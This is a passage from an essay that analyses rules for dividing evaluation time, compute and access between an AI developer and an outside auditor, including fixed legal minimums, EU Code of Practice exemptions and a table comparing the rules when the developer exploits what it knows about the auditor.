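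This is 2.5 points better than sharing every part equally, and requires throwing away more than a quarter of the pool. The developer would also have to be unable to use the discarded resources. Chips left unused in an audit are still in the developer's data centre, and if it could use them afterwards, it would have a reason to lie again. Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, looks for more efficient honest rules for two parties, including some in which each buys items with virtual money at prices that depend on the other's preferences.

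Divide and choose discards nothing, but, as described earlier, honesty is only the divider's safest policy and not always its best.

### A fixed minimum

A law or contract could state how much time, compute and access an auditor must get. Neither side would have to report how much it values these resources, and outsiders could easily check the number of days. The main risk is that whoever writes the rule misjudges how much the auditor needs.

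If the minimum is the first ten days and all the credits, the auditor has 40 + 6.4 + 35 = 81.4 points and the developer keeps 52.9. The auditor can also run a test that needs ten unbroken days, which none of the procedures above guarantees. But if the model has the problem that shows up only after fine-tuning, the same package is really worth 44.3 points to the auditor because it contains no accelerator-hours. A sensible minimum would therefore include some of every resource.

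Recent evaluations give some idea of how many days to require. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that in 2025 METR had three weeks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 for biological risks in eight days. A ten-day minimum would have lengthened only the last of these, and it could have shortened the other two if it encouraged developers to treat ten days as normal.

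The EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing so far to a fixed minimum, but it requires only that an outside evaluation happen, not that the evaluator get a set amount of resources. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version made external evaluation mandatory after earlier discussions about dropping it. The Code is voluntary, however, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists exemptions. A developer can go without external evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

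Exemptions like these bring back the problem of honest reporting. A developer can exaggerate how closely a new model resembles an old one, even though it has no valuations to misstate. It can also lobby for a low minimum before the rule takes effect. A contract could refer to an outside standard that experts update more often than legislators change a law. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to one such standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

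The table compares the rules in the original example, first with honest or cautious play, and then with a developer that knows the auditor's values and exploits them while the auditor stays honest. Each pair of figures lists the developer's points first. The half-mark and surplus rules use the line that begins with the accelerator-hours.

| Rule (invented example) | What each side reveals | Honest or cautious play | Developer exploits its knowledge |
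|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and choose, developer divides | One even split; one choice | 50 and 50–82.5 | 82.5 and 50 |
| Divide and choose, auditor divides | One even split; one choice | 50–82.5 and 50 | No further gain |
| Divide and Choose with bids and cash | A bid and a payment between piles | 50–72.5 each | 95 and 50 |
| Bid and Sell, developer sells | A bid; prices or purchases | 85 and 60 | 95 and 50 |
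| Cut midway between half-marks | A half-mark | 71.25 and 72.5 | Almost 82.5 and 50 |
| Surplus procedure | All values | 71.7 each | Almost 82.5 and 50 |
| Adjusted winner | All values | 71.7 each | 82 and 51 |
| Half of every part to each side | Nothing | 50 each | No gain |
| Honest rule that discards resources | All values | 52.5 each | No gain |
| Fixed minimum of ten days and all credits | Nothing | 52.9 and 81.4 | No gain, unless it can claim an exemption |
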